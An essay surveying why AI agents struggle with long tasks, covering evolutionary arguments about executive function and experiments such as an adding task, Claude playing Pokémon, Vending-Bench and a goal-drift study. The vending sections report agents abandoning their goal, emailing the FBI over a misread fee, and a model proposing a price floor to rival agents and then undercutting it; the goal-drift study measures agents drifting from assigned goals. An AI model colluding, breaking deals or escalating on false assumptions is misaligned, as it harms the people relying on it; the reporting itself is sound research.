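Erdil suggested that low variation between people is the sign of strong selection for an ability. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as their neighbor's for genetic reasons, but one person could easily be ten times as productive as another at mathematical research. Strong selection brings almost everyone close to the same high level. People then call the ability easy, because they judge difficulty by how far the best performers are ahead of ordinary ones. Minsky had said that we are least aware of what our minds do best, and Erdil's argument adds a reason why we also fail to admire it.

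Erdil also offered a forecasting rule as one signal among many. Among people who have trained at a task for the same length of time, the further the best are ahead of the median, the sooner machines should be able to do it.

Erdil later illustrated his rule with chess in a debate with Barnett that Epoch AI published in 2025. They discussed how chess programs needed roughly a 100,000-fold increase in computing power and software efficiency to go from middling club player to world champion. Human brains differ very little in size or energy use, so if some play chess as though they had 100,000 times the resources of others, natural selection can't have done much to tune brains for chess. But a world champion has also studied far longer than a club player, and Erdil's rule applies only to people with equal training, which weakens the illustration.

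In the December essay, Erdil used these ideas to predict which work AI would take over early. He listed the abstract parts of mathematics and science, including AI research, as well as software engineering, art that needs no physical skill, and large parts of senior management. He expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later. The skills he treated as hard for AI were still Moravec's original ones, perception and movement, and did not include staying on task.

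Senior management is on the early list because Erdil classed it as a very new skill that people are particularly bad at, with enormous differences between the best and the rest. By the evolutionary logic alone, that made it one of the easier jobs to automate, though he also expected a shortage of training data and social and legal reasons to keep people in the top jobs. Its place on the list is odd if long-term persistence is hard, because running a large organization means holding to some goals for years.

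### From reasoning to agency

By the time of his 2025 debate with Matthew Barnett, an Epoch colleague who expected faster progress, Erdil had shifted his emphasis to agency and executive function. They were debating why models that reasoned so well did so little of the world's work, and Erdil argued that most jobs depend on these abilities. Executive function is the psychologists' term for the abilities that let a person plan, keep attention on a goal and change course when circumstances change. Nearly everyone has these abilities to some degree, so people don't find them impressive. Erdil thought they were probably harder to reproduce than more impressive abilities, because evolution had probably done more to optimize them.

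This extended the December argument by making low variation the main reason for adding a new item to the list of hard skills. Low variation had previously been a supporting signal that helped explain why seeing and moving look easy.

Erdil and Barnett's evidence for the weakness itself was mostly anecdotal. Barnett had been trying to get Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, to do routine chores. It looked at the same content again and again, or got stuck on a page because the button for continuing didn't say "next". Barnett thought a language model would probably have given a reasonable answer if asked what to click. Claude, similarly, got stuck for days in one cave of a Pokémon game that it could have explained to a human player. Erdil contrasted this with programming contests, where models had gone in five years from below nearly all human programmers to among the best in the world. He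 saw improvement in agency, but no trend steep enough to extrapolate.

Barnett and Erdil disagreed about what models were missing. Barnett thought it was mainly coherence over time, because a model would start to lose the broad outline of a conversation after a few hours. Erdil thought that acting sensibly was a separate ability, and that models lacked both. His examples were puzzles by Colin Fraser, a critic of language models, who gave models a simple command line and a little money to spend. In one puzzle, a single file in a numbered series contains a password. The model learns that if it opens a file and finds it empty, every file with a lower number is empty too. The password must therefore be in the last file, but the models opened files at random and paid a dollar each time. In another puzzle, the password is worth three dollars and could be in any of ten files. Finding it costs $5.50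 on average, so the right move is not to play, but the models usually played.

These puzzles take only a few steps, so losing coherence over a long task can't explain why a model fails them. This supports Erdil's claim that coherence isn't the whole problem. But the puzzles test whether a model can recognize when an action's drawbacks outweigh its benefits, and a worker could be poor at that and still be very persistent. Erdil's concept of agency is broader than persistence, so some of the evidence about agency has little bearing on persistence.

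Erdil and Barnett applied the same idea to research in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They went through 14 tasks that make up a medical scientist's job and judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six, only one of which was among the five most important. To take over research completely, they argued, AI would need to run lab equipment, work with colleagues and have the executive functioning to finish long, complex projects. This is consistent with the December essay, which had put only the abstract parts of research on the early list, but the obstacle had changed from a shortage of good data to a set of missing abilities, now including persistence. The labels were their own guesses, so the count reflects how they saw the work more than how hard each task would turn out to be.

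In late April, Erdil (2025) applied the paradox to the speed of machines in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*. He wrote that computers might be billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but were only about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at agentic tasks such as those of Deep Research, an OpenAI system that searches the web and writes reports. He expected the advantage to keep shrinking as AI moved into work for which evolution had better prepared the human brain.

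The three figures fit that account, but engineering could also explain them. Engineers had been speeding up computer arithmetic for about eighty years, while Deep Research was less than three months old. Agents also generate a lot of reasoning for every action they take, which would slow them down whatever the evolutionary history of the task.

### Is the pursuit of long-term goals old?

All of this assumes that agency is an old skill. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel challenged this in an April 2025 interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. His guests had worked together at Epoch AI and had just founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Patel is an investor in the company.

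Besiroglu presented Moravec's paradox as central to how they thought about AI. Advanced language appeared perhaps 100,000 years ago, and chess and Go much later. AI systems had caught up quickly in all three because none had made much difference to survival when it first appeared. Besiroglu warned against reading too much into this. A person who wins programming contests is usually a good engineer, but the link is weaker in machines. OpenAI's o3-mini, which seemed to be the best model at contest problems at the time, wasn't the best at helping people write software.

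Patel accepted the framework but used it to reach the opposite conclusion. He said that an animal can't book a flight or do an office job any more than a language model can. Humans are different because they can make a plan and carry it out in surroundings their instincts never prepared them for. If so, long-term planning evolved recently, and AI should master it soon.

Erdil replied that the gap between humans and animals comes mostly from culture. Animals have to learn from raw experience, but human children also learn from what other people say and do, which is far more efficient training data. Pope estimates in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that even a brain adjusting itself only twice a second makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a twenty-year generation. Part of what it learns then passes to the next generation through culture. On this view, humans didn't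 need a new faculty for planning to pull ahead of animals. Erdil said that animals already have many of the abilities a good worker needs, including sophisticated movement and, he thought, the pursuit of long-term goals.

If that is right, language models, which have absorbed more human culture than any person, lack the abilities that people share with lions. Erdil said that giving AI systems the abilities of animals might be enough to produce artificial general intelligence.

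Patel objected that evolution had given the animals their goals. His example was a lion, which stalks gazelles with great skill but would be at a loss if someone put it in the Sahara and told it to find lizards instead. Erdil answered that the genome is too small to hold much knowledge of hunting. He added that a human without the relevant experience would do only slightly better than the lion.

That last claim is doubtful, and Erdil offered little support for it beyond guessing that Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist whom Patel had recently interviewed, would agree. Even if it is true, it would show how much people depend on inherited knowledge, not that they lack persistence. A person stranded in a desert may try everything they can think of and still die because they don't know what is edible.

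The genome argument is a better reply, but it supports Erdil's case less than he suggested. If genes can't store a hunting plan, they must pass on something more compact, such as hunger, fear, an interest in things that move, and good rules for learning from success and failure. Hunger does much to keep a lion on task, because the lion keeps feeling it until it has eaten. An office worker who has to reconcile accounts by Friday has no similar drive to finish them. The worker has to remember the instruction, work out what would count as progress, and keep going despite hunger, boredom and interruptions from colleagues.

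Pursuing an instinctive goal and pursuing an assigned one are different abilities, and Patel and Erdil were each talking about a different one. Animals can take on assigned goals to some extent. A guide dog will lead its owner to a shop that means nothing to the dog, but only after many months of training, and the trainer can't explain a new errand to it in a sentence. Holding on to a goal that somebody has described in words, and breaking it into unfamiliar steps, depends on language and must be about as recent as language.

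Other parts of persistence seem to be evolutionarily old. An animal that loses a scent searches for it, and one whose path is blocked will usually try another. Instinct can still fail badly at such tasks, as it does in Moravec's example of the wasp and its burrow. Moravec proposed a weak pain signal for his knocking robot. A mechanism that small and general would fit easily into a genome, and a similar one could have helped Operator when it looped through the same web pages.

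Erdil's test of variation also gives a mixed result. Almost every adult can cook a meal, notice that the rice is burning and save the rest, but far fewer can finish a doctoral thesis, and those who do differ greatly in how long they take. Patel remarked that he was easily distracted and found it hard to keep a long plan in his head, and that he was only slightly better at this than the models. By Erdil's rule, everyday persistence should be hard for machines and month-long projects should be easier than they look, even though such projects consist largely of everyday persistence.

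The evolutionary argument's prediction for persistence therefore depends on which part of persistence an agent lacks. An agent that forgets its instructions lacks the recent part, and Patel's optimism would apply. An agent that remembers its instructions but doesn't notice that it is going in circles lacks something much older. The stories people told in early 2025 include both kinds of failure: Barnett's long conversations are an example of forgetting, and the loops are an example of not noticing. The loops favor Erdil a little, though this evidence is anecdotal.

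Patel had another reason for optimism, which didn't depend on evolution. Turning a text predictor into a good chatbot had taken about 1 percent more computation, and adding reasoning had taken a similarly small share. Long-term agency might need just as little. Besiroglu answered that reasoning looked easy only because of everything developers had built first, and that it would have seemed insurmountable in 2015. After years of work, he thought, agency might well look simple too. When Patel pointed out that programs had already won at StarCraft, a strategy game that demands sustained planning, Erdil replied that a game is a narrow environment and that general agency is very different. The reply is fair, but it applies equally to chess, which Erdil had used as evidence that reasoning was easy for machines.

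### Work that nobody wrote down

A rival explanation attributes the models' weakness to their training data rather than to evolution. Developers train language models on existing text, and very little of it records anyone staying on a task. *Process vs. Product* argues that the most advanced AI systems were next-word predictors because developers knew how to get trillions of examples for predicting words, not because predicting words is uniquely useful. Most of those examples come from finished work, such as published proofs and final code, which leaves out the failed attempts and debugging that came before it.

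*A Bear Case* gives a starker version, in which a model is competent at problems whose solutions appear in its training data, at closely related problems, and at little else. Such a model would seem knowledgeable on subjects people have written a lot about, but it would get lost during a long task whose intermediate steps nobody had described.

Erdil conceded much of this account. In his debate with Barnett, he imagined someone from the future handing over a trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) that recorded models making plans and carrying them out. He thought it more than 80 percent likely that this could easily be enough to give existing models the agency they lacked. But no such data existed, and nobody knew what it would cost to produce. Barnett suggested recording people at work. That might make models just good enough for reinforcement learning, in which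 developers could keep the models' successful attempts and train them further on those. Erdil said this was probably the most promising route he could see.

The two accounts are more compatible than this suggests. Children learn to run errands without reading a trillion tokens about carrying out plans. Evolution may explain why people don't need such records, but models couldn't do the same because they lacked them. Erdil had already combined the two accounts in December 2024, when he wrote that AI should master tasks early if evolution had done little to prepare people for them and if AI could train on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime.

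They come apart when a skill is old but well recorded, or recent but poorly recorded:

| Skill | If only evolutionary tuning mattered | If only training records mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Writing short programs (recent, well recorded) | Early | Early |
| Running a large company (recent, poorly recorded) | Early | Late |
| Naming objects in photographs (old, well recorded since about 2010) | Late | Early, once the records exist |
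| Handling objects by touch (old, poorly recorded) | Late | Late |

Object naming is the one informative case with a clear outcome by 2025. It supports the explanation based on records, since programs became good at naming objects only after ImageNet supplied the labeled photographs. But faster hardware also helped, as did a network design based on the visual cortex, so the result was partly due to evolution.

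The accounts differ most in what they predict about persistence once developers produce the missing data. If agents lacked persistence only because records of it were missing, they should become persistent in any kind of work for which developers can generate and score enough attempts, no matter how long ago the skill evolved. If evolution's tuning also matters, agents should still need much more practice than people, and their persistence should carry over poorly to unfamiliar work.

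By 2025 developers could generate such data, at least where a computer could check the result. In the interview *How Does Claude 4 Think?* (2025), Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken of Anthropic distinguished a task's intellectual complexity from the time it takes. They said that reinforcement learning, given the right feedback, had brought models to expert level on intellectually complex tasks, though this had been shown conclusively only in competitive programming and mathematics. Nobody had yet shown the same for long-running work.

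Karpathy invoked Moravec's paradox in 2024. He later attributed the models' uneven abilities to how easily someone can check an answer and reward a correct one, according to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*. This explanation and the evolutionary one differ on tasks such as restructuring a large body of code. That work is long and needs persistence, but tests can check it, so by Karpathy's later reasoning models should improve at it sooner than at giving short business advice that nobody can score.

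### Executive function

The idea that language models lack executive function predates these debates. *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*, written when AutoGPT and other early agents were new, compares a language model to a person with excellent automatic language processing but no executive function, no goal-directed agency and no memory of past events. It treats the missing abilities as parts that engineers could add by building software around the model, and predicts that the crude early versions would improve. It discusses evolution and training data very little. If models lack only a place to store notes and a routine for consulting them, the problem could be fairly easy to fix.

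"Easy knowledge, hard persistence" is a convenient label, but it isn't Moravec's phrase, and it combines several arguments that support different forecasts. The evolutionary explanation gives reason to expect slow progress, while explanations based on missing records, weak feedback or poor software around the model give reason to expect the difficulty to shrink as soon as developers work on it directly.

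In a December 2025 essay, Dearborn again described the models as lacking executive function, then published a correction two weeks later. Agents were changing quickly. On January 4, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that the late-2025 models GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 felt like an inflection point where "a whole bunch of much harder coding problems open up". This was one experienced user's impression, and it concerned coding, where records are plentiful and tests can check the work.

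## Experiments that separated persistence from knowledge, 2025–2026

An agent that gets stuck may lack persistence, or it may lack a fact it needs to continue. We can't tell which from most of the anecdotes told in early 2025. An experimenter can find out by giving a model all the facts and the plan, then checking whether it still fails when the task is long.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) separated planning, or deciding what steps to take, from execution, or carrying them out. Other researchers had found that models failed at simple puzzles once the puzzles got longer, and some concluded that the models couldn't really reason. But in at least one of those tests, the models had followed a correct plan for many steps before going wrong, so they may have known what to do and made a mistake while doing it.

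### A task with nothing to work out

The task is to add up numbers. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. On each turn it gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after both words is 57. The dictionary and the sequence of words give the model all the knowledge and planning the task requires.

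The main test used seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time, but within 15 turns even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

The models were almost perfect at each part of the step alone, whether looking up words or adding two numbers. When they were given the numbers and only had to keep the total, accuracy declined slowly. It declined much faster when they also had to do the lookup. So the models had trouble keeping track of a changing quantity while doing something else. A minority of the errors were failures to follow the answer format. Qwen3-8B made this mistake most often, because it kept writing out its sums in the space reserved for the answer, which the rules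 forbade.

Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones, though most of the smaller ones had also been nearly perfect on the first step. Extra knowledge, which people usually see as the benefit of size, was no use here. Running a smaller model several times on each turn and taking the most common answer helped only slightly.

### How errors compound

Suppose a model carries out each step correctly with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task. Its chance of getting through H steps is then p multiplied by itself H times, or p^H. To find the length at which it succeeds half the time, set p^H = 0.5 and take logarithms:

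H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

At 99 percent accuracy, H is −0.6931 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps. At 99.9 percent, it is about 693 steps. When accuracy is high, H is close to 0.693 divided by the error rate, so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes H about ten times as long.

Sinha and colleagues named their paper after this result. A test of single questions would show the change from 99 to 99.9 percent as a gain of less than one point, and progress would seem to slow even though the model could do tasks ten times as long. Moravec had applied the same arithmetic when he discarded methods that weren't reliable enough for the Stanford Cart's twenty moves.

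The formula leaves out error recovery, but it's easy to add. If a model makes errors at a rate e and repairs a share r of them before they do harm, only e × (1 − r) of its steps do lasting damage. With one error in a hundred steps and nine in ten repaired, one step in a thousand does lasting damage, so 99 percent accuracy behaves roughly like 99.9 percent.

| Accuracy per step | Steps until success falls to 50%, no repairs | The same, with nine in ten errors repaired |
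|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 | about 69 |
| 99% | about 69 | about 693 |
| 99.9% | about 693 | about 6,931 |

A developer can therefore get a model to complete tasks ten times as long without reducing how often it makes mistakes. If each repair takes twenty extra steps, a 1 percent error rate makes the work about a fifth longer, and the extra steps can go wrong too. These drawbacks matter much less than the tenfold gain.

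Independence and constant accuracy are big assumptions. The philosopher Toby Ord's half-life model of long tasks also assumes a constant failure rate, but per minute of human working time. In the adding task, both assumptions failed almost at once. A model that stayed at 99 percent accuracy would have lasted about 69 turns before falling below half. Qwen3-32B started out nearly perfect but fell below half within 15 turns, as a model with constant accuracy would do only if that accuracy were about 95 percent or lower. Its accuracy must have dropped as it went along.

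### Planted mistakes

The drop had two likely causes. Models may get worse as the text they are reading gets longer, whatever it contains, or because the text contains their own mistakes.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's earlier mistakes lead to later ones. They replaced its previous answers with right and wrong ones in set proportions, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the previous answers were correct, accuracy was lower than at the start, so the length of the conversation explained part of the drop. Accuracy fell further as the researchers added more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. Developers train language models to continue text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a conversation full of mistakes is another mistake.

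Model size helped with only one of these problems. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record was correct, but planted errors still made them worse.

Reasoning before answering did help. The researchers repeated the test with versions of Qwen3 trained by reinforcement learning to think before they reply. Accuracy at turn 100 hardly changed, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. This might be because reinforcement learning rewards getting the task right rather than continuing the text plausibly, or because the software deletes the model's reasoning after each turn, so the model approaches every turn afresh. The experiment wasn't designed to separate these explanations, though the models' reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers, which slightly favors the second.

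Simpler remedies worked less well. Telling ordinary models to think step by step did not remove the effect. Telling models to recheck their previous total helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checks soon filled their context windows. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly benefited and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check. Hiding all but the most recent turns helped a lot, but this task is unusual because the model needs only the dictionary and the last total. An agent halfway through a software project needs more of its history.

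Self-conditioning can't explain a model's first mistake, because there are no earlier mistakes to condition on. The researchers counted a run as failed after one mistake, so self-conditioning can't have caused the collapse within 15 turns either. It can affect only what happens after the first mistake. The recovery arithmetic assumed that every error has the same nine-in-ten chance of repair. If a model conditions on its own errors, each unrepaired error makes the next more likely, so the benefit of recovery could be smaller than the table suggests, or larger if repairing an error also removes it from the record.

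The researchers also measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't get past six. With reasoning, the limit was 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2,176 for GPT-5. By the compounding formula, GPT-5's result implies about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps. A model could in principle add a list all at once rather than in order, so the researchers repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, which are harder to shortcut. Without reasoning, no model could multiply even two matrices, but all of them did much better with it.

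This is the clearest evidence that a model can know everything a task requires and still fail because the task is long. It is less certain how far this applies to agents at work. An agent with access to a computer could do the whole task with a few lines of code. To look for self-conditioning in more realistic settings, the researchers searched other people's records of failed agents for repeated mistakes that led to further mistakes. They judged that about 20 percent of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, looked like self-conditioning, as did 33 percent on a shopping test and 48 percent on a simulated household. But an agent that repeats a failed action may simply have no better idea, and nobody added or removed errors in those records to test whether earlier mistakes caused the later ones.

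Sinha and colleagues also contrast the models with people, who usually get better at a task with practice, but they didn't test any people. Someone adding 2,000 numbers without a break would probably make mistakes too, though few people would make one in the first 15.

### Stuck in a cave

In February 2025, David Hershey of Anthropic began streaming Claude's attempts to play Pokémon Red, a children's adventure game from the 1990s. Claude receives a picture of the screen, reasons about it in writing, and presses buttons. It can read only a limited amount of text at a time, so it keeps notes in files. The software that connects a model to its task is called a harness.

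Pokémon is a good way to test persistence separately from knowledge, because the models have read the walkthroughs. Claude had been stuck for days in Mt. Moon, a cave near the start of the game. It took 78 hours to get out on its second attempt at the game, according to *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, which was written during the third attempt. Claude walked in loops, tried to talk to opponents it had already beaten, and searched solid walls for exits. Its knowledge sometimes made things worse. For example, it knew that a certain road led to the next city, so it looked for a nonexistent route around the cave.

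That attempt ended after 35,000 actions because Claude needed to talk to a particular character but kept repeating the same series of other actions. Hershey then gave it a better system for keeping notes, and its navigation improved. But on the next attempt Claude lost a battle, reappeared outside Mt. Moon, concluded that it had already got through the cave, and deleted its notes on the route. The files had stored everything correctly, but better storage can't prevent Claude from misjudging its own progress, as it did here.

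The author and a friend who watched the stream put most of this down to poor executive function. A commenter on the post preferred to separate memory, vision and executive function, and guessed that Claude's executive function might even be as good as a person's. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, which draws on an interview with Hershey, lists poor vision among the main causes. Claude sees a still image, enters a few moves and then sees another still image, so it can't see the character walk into a tree in between. An agent in that position may repeat a move because it can't tell that the move did nothing.

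The same commenter objected to the claim that Claude played worse than a six-year-old. The commenter had failed, at eight or nine, to get out of the game's first room, where the player has to stand on a mat and press down. Nobody had run the comparison, so the post's figure of 26 hours for an average player is only a rough standard and probably comes from people who play a lot of games.

The next four Claude models got no further in the story. Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, got through Mt. Moon with little trouble. According to *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon*, it saw much better, read its own notes more reliably, and noticed sooner when it was repeating itself. It still got stuck for weeks at a time later in the game. The table combines that account with *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, which covers what happened afterward. A step in the table is one round of reasoning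 followed by some button presses.

| Place | Opus 4.5's steps | What held it up |
|---|---|---|
| Erika's gym | about 8,000 before it left | Walked past a tree it needed to cut down |
| Team Rocket's hideout | about 9,000 on one obstacle | Ignored two floor tiles in plain view |
| Silph Co. | just over 50,000 | Took a key on the floor for a character or a worthless item |
| Safari Zone | about 8,000 | Nothing serious |
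| Cinnabar Mansion | about 112,000 | Couldn't work out which switch moved which barrier |
| Victory Road | never finished | Couldn't find the floor switches for the boulders |

Most of these look like failures of perception, but what Opus 4.5 saw depended partly on what it expected to see, so a wrong assumption could hide the evidence against it. It could recognize a tree, and sometimes saw the one outside the gym on its way back, once it had stopped looking for an open path. It was especially likely to misread the screen near its goal. After hours of searching for an elevator, for example, it mistook a gray wall for one. This is another way for the independence assumption to fail, because the same model, looking again with the same assumption in its notes, is likely to make the same mistake.

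Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps, where Opus 4.5 had needed roughly 200,000, and then spent months on the same boulder puzzles. Average accuracy per step conceals this kind of failure, because a single step that a model can't do will stop it, however good it is at everything else. A viewer who commented on the May 2026 account thought that Opus 4.6 could see the switch but usually mistook it for decoration. At one point it wrote down what a switch looked like, which helped with later puzzles until it deleted the note while tidying its files. On this view, vision, inference and memory all contributed to the apparent failure to see the switch.

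Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026. It could see the switches and sometimes reason its way to a solution, though one puzzle took it nearly a day. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* attributes this to small improvements adding up rather than a leap in intelligence. Hershey had also changed the harness. The new version let Claude zoom in on the screen, save screenshots and enter more moves per step, but removed the second copy of Claude that checked on the first. Nobody has run the older models in the new harness, so the step counts are hard to compare, and it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from the model.

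Other developers showed how much a harness can help a model. GPT-5.1 finished Pokémon Crystal, a longer game, in 9,454 steps and 108 hours, about three times as long as a human player takes. Its harness drew a map as it explored, and its prompts included an instruction to explore everything first, so it relied much less on its vision and memory. By June 2026, Qué!'s *Claude Fable 5 es tan potente que se ha pasado Pokémon Rojo* (2026) had reported that Claude Fable 5 completed FireRed, a remake of the original game, by itself.

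In one sense Claude always had persistence. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up* points out that a person who played this badly would have given up long before the end. Viewers kept declaring the run doomed, and Claude kept stumbling on the answer. It even went back to the Safari Zone for an item it had missed and needed to push the boulders. The post's main conclusion was that "persistence does wonders". Claude persisted like William Shanks, who calculated digits of pi for years without noticing that one was wrong. In the early runs it lacked the ability to recover from mistakes, much of which depended on perception and memory.

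One viewer of Opus 4.5 suggested that something like boredom might help a model escape from loops. Moravec had proposed the same remedy for his knocking robot in 1988. Opus 4.7 provides a rough test of the idea, because it dropped tasks that weren't working sooner than earlier models did. This helped it within puzzles, where it tried new tactics sooner. But commenters noticed that it also abandoned puzzles it could have solved, and once went to fetch a light for a tunnel it could already navigate. Judging whether it is making progress is harder for an agent than getting bored, but it has to do this to avoid both getting stuck and wasting effort on travel by leaving too early.

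### Running a vending machine

Running a business is a different kind of test because it has no puzzles and no end. In February 2025, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, who run Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put language models in charge of a simulated vending machine in *Vending-Bench* (2025). They wanted every step to be easy, so that any failure would come from the length of the task.

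The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It has to find suppliers, order products by email, stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. A second agent stands in for a human worker and does the physical jobs. Each run lasts up to 2,000 messages, often several simulated months, and ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The agent can read only the last 30,000 tokens of its history but has unlimited space for notes. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and scored it on its final net worth, which includes unsold stock. They also had one person do the job for five hours, with no previous knowledge of it.

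| Player | Average net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned far more than the person on average, but in its worst run it sold nothing. In its best run it kept track of stock and daily sales throughout, and worked out that it sold more on weekends. So the model had the knowledge and skills to do the job well, but sometimes failed completely. The comparison with a human is weak evidence, because the model had five runs and the person had only one, which gave the model more chances to do something disastrous.

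The shortest Claude 3.5 Sonnet run, of about 18 simulated days, shows how the failures developed. The model assumed that an order had arrived when it hadn't, so its attempts to stock the machine failed. It also misremembered the rules, believing that ten days without sales would end the game. It wrote urgent emails to executives who didn't exist, announced that it was closing the business, and then found that the daily fee was still leaving its account. It took this for a crime and tried to contact the FBI. The original mistake would have been easy to fix, since the products were due within days. The model failed to recover because it reacted to each consequence of the mistake without rechecking the assumption behind it, and it ended up abandoning its goal.

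Most models also did less each day as the runs went on, especially after about day 120, and o3-mini spent long periods only waiting for the next morning.

Backlund and Petersson checked whether the agents broke down when their history outgrew the 30,000 tokens they could read. They found no clear relationship and concluded that limited memory wasn't the cause. This rules out the simple explanation that an agent works well until it can no longer read its early instructions. Poor use of memory could still be a cause. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, wrote a long summary of every day in its notes and never looked at them again.

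Andon Labs later made the test harder. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the new version, which lasts a full simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the money in the bank at the end. Andon Labs estimates by calculation that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000, though nobody has done so. Epoch AI notes that even the best models earn only a small fraction of that amount.

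Claude Opus 4.7 finished with the most money in results that Andon Labs presented at a 2026 conference, ahead of GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 (AI Engineer, 2026). Claude Fable 5, which had completed a Pokémon game by itself, finished behind all three. A run takes about 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer for the other tests on the company's chart. Andon Labs also runs a version in which several agents compete for the same customers. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported in August that Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in this version, more than GPT-5.6 Sol or Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to the others and soon undercut it. The $11,182 is not comparable with the $63,000, which is an estimate for a machine with no rivals.

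An agent that stays on task all year can still earn little if it bargains badly or stocks the wrong drinks. As the early breakdowns become rarer, the score reflects persistence less and business sense more. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test in which agents run vending machines at several sites, also criticizes measuring only the final result, because it reveals little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

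Andon Labs has also run a real AI-operated vending machine at Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a year. Petersson told Fortune (2026) that after six months it was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring", and that he doubted people could do much better now. He gave no figures, and his company makes its money from such agents. Still, if the machine was boring, the agent was at least avoiding dramatic failures such as emailing the FBI.

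### Keeping to a goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues deliberately tried to talk agents out of their goals in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, a 2025 conference paper, which nobody did in the Pokémon and vending trials. They put four models in charge of investments at an imaginary firm and gave each a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The available stocks were either profitable but polluting or clean but unprofitable, so every purchase showed which goal the model was pursuing.

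The main measure of goal drift is how much the share of its budget that a model invests in line with its goal falls when something pulls it the other way. A model that invests 80 percent in line with its goal when left alone, and 60 percent when pulled away, scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A score of 1 would mean that the share had dropped from 100 percent to zero. The researchers ran each condition 20 times.

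In one experiment, models received emails and news articles for 30 simulated quarters that favored the opposite of their assigned goal, though nobody told them to change it. Models assigned to reduce emissions drifted by 0.25 to 0.37, and those assigned to make profits drifted by 0.51 to 0.93. Adding a few sentences to the instructions saying that this was the model's only goal almost eliminated the drift, which makes it doubtful that the models had lost track of their goals. A human fund manager with vague instructions might also take notice of repeated complaints from stakeholders. The stronger models, which should be better at reading a situation, drifted the most in the profit condition.

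The other experiment is a better test of persistence. Its instructions, all strongly worded, told the models to make money first, for 2 to 64 quarters, and then to go back to reducing emissions and sell the dirty stocks they had accumulated. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of making money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after a first phase of about 90,000 tokens.

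Claude 3.5 Sonnet did leave many of its old stocks unsold in the hardest version, which had the longest first phase and hostile emails afterward, scoring 0.72 on a separate measure of inaction. Yet it stated the right goal whenever the researchers asked at the end of a run, so it had retained the goal without fully acting on it. GPT-4o mini usually stated a goal that had shifted, so the goal itself had changed. All four models were worse at undoing their earlier actions than at choosing correctly from then on.

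To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues changed the record of the first phase. When they replaced it with one long meaningless message of the same length, most of the drift went away, so distance from the instructions wasn't the main cause. When they replaced the model's own earlier actions with repeated nonsense, drift increased with the number of repetitions, though they call this result only suggestive because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant. When they erased the record but kept the portfolio, drift no longer grew with the length of the first phase. These results suggest that the models were copying the pattern of their own earlier behavior.

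Models also copy their own past actions in self-conditioning, but here those actions weren't mistakes, because the models had pursued profits while they were instructed to. In both experiments, an agent did better when it saw less of its own history, which is the opposite of what one would expect if it mainly needed more memory.

The four models date from 2024, and none of them reasoned at length before acting. Arike and colleagues advise against using their test to compare newer models, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet already did so well on it.

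### One skill or several

Persistence in models is made up of separate abilities, as it was in Shanks, and a model can be strong in one and weak in another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept its goal through 64 quarters of a trading simulation, but gave up on running a vending machine within about 18 days, after wrongly assuming that an order had arrived. Opus 4.5 never gave up on Pokémon, but spent 50,000 steps in a building where the key it needed was lying on the floor.

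These abilities are related, though. Reasoning before each answer protected models against their own earlier mistakes, and good notes helped Claude navigate and recover. An agent that can't track its progress can't detect that it needs to recover. This may be why several of these abilities improved together between early 2025 and mid-2026, including the ability to leave a loop, which would be among the older and harder ones according to the evolutionary argument.

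The adding task shows that a model can have knowledge without persistence. It can have every fact and the complete plan and still fail, and larger models did better at the task even though there was nothing more to know. The opposite case, in which a model persists without the relevant knowledge, is harder to find in these trials. Opus 4.6 could keep pushing boulders for months, but knowing what a floor switch looks like would have saved it most of that time. It had read about the switches in walkthroughs, but that didn't help it recognize one on the screen.

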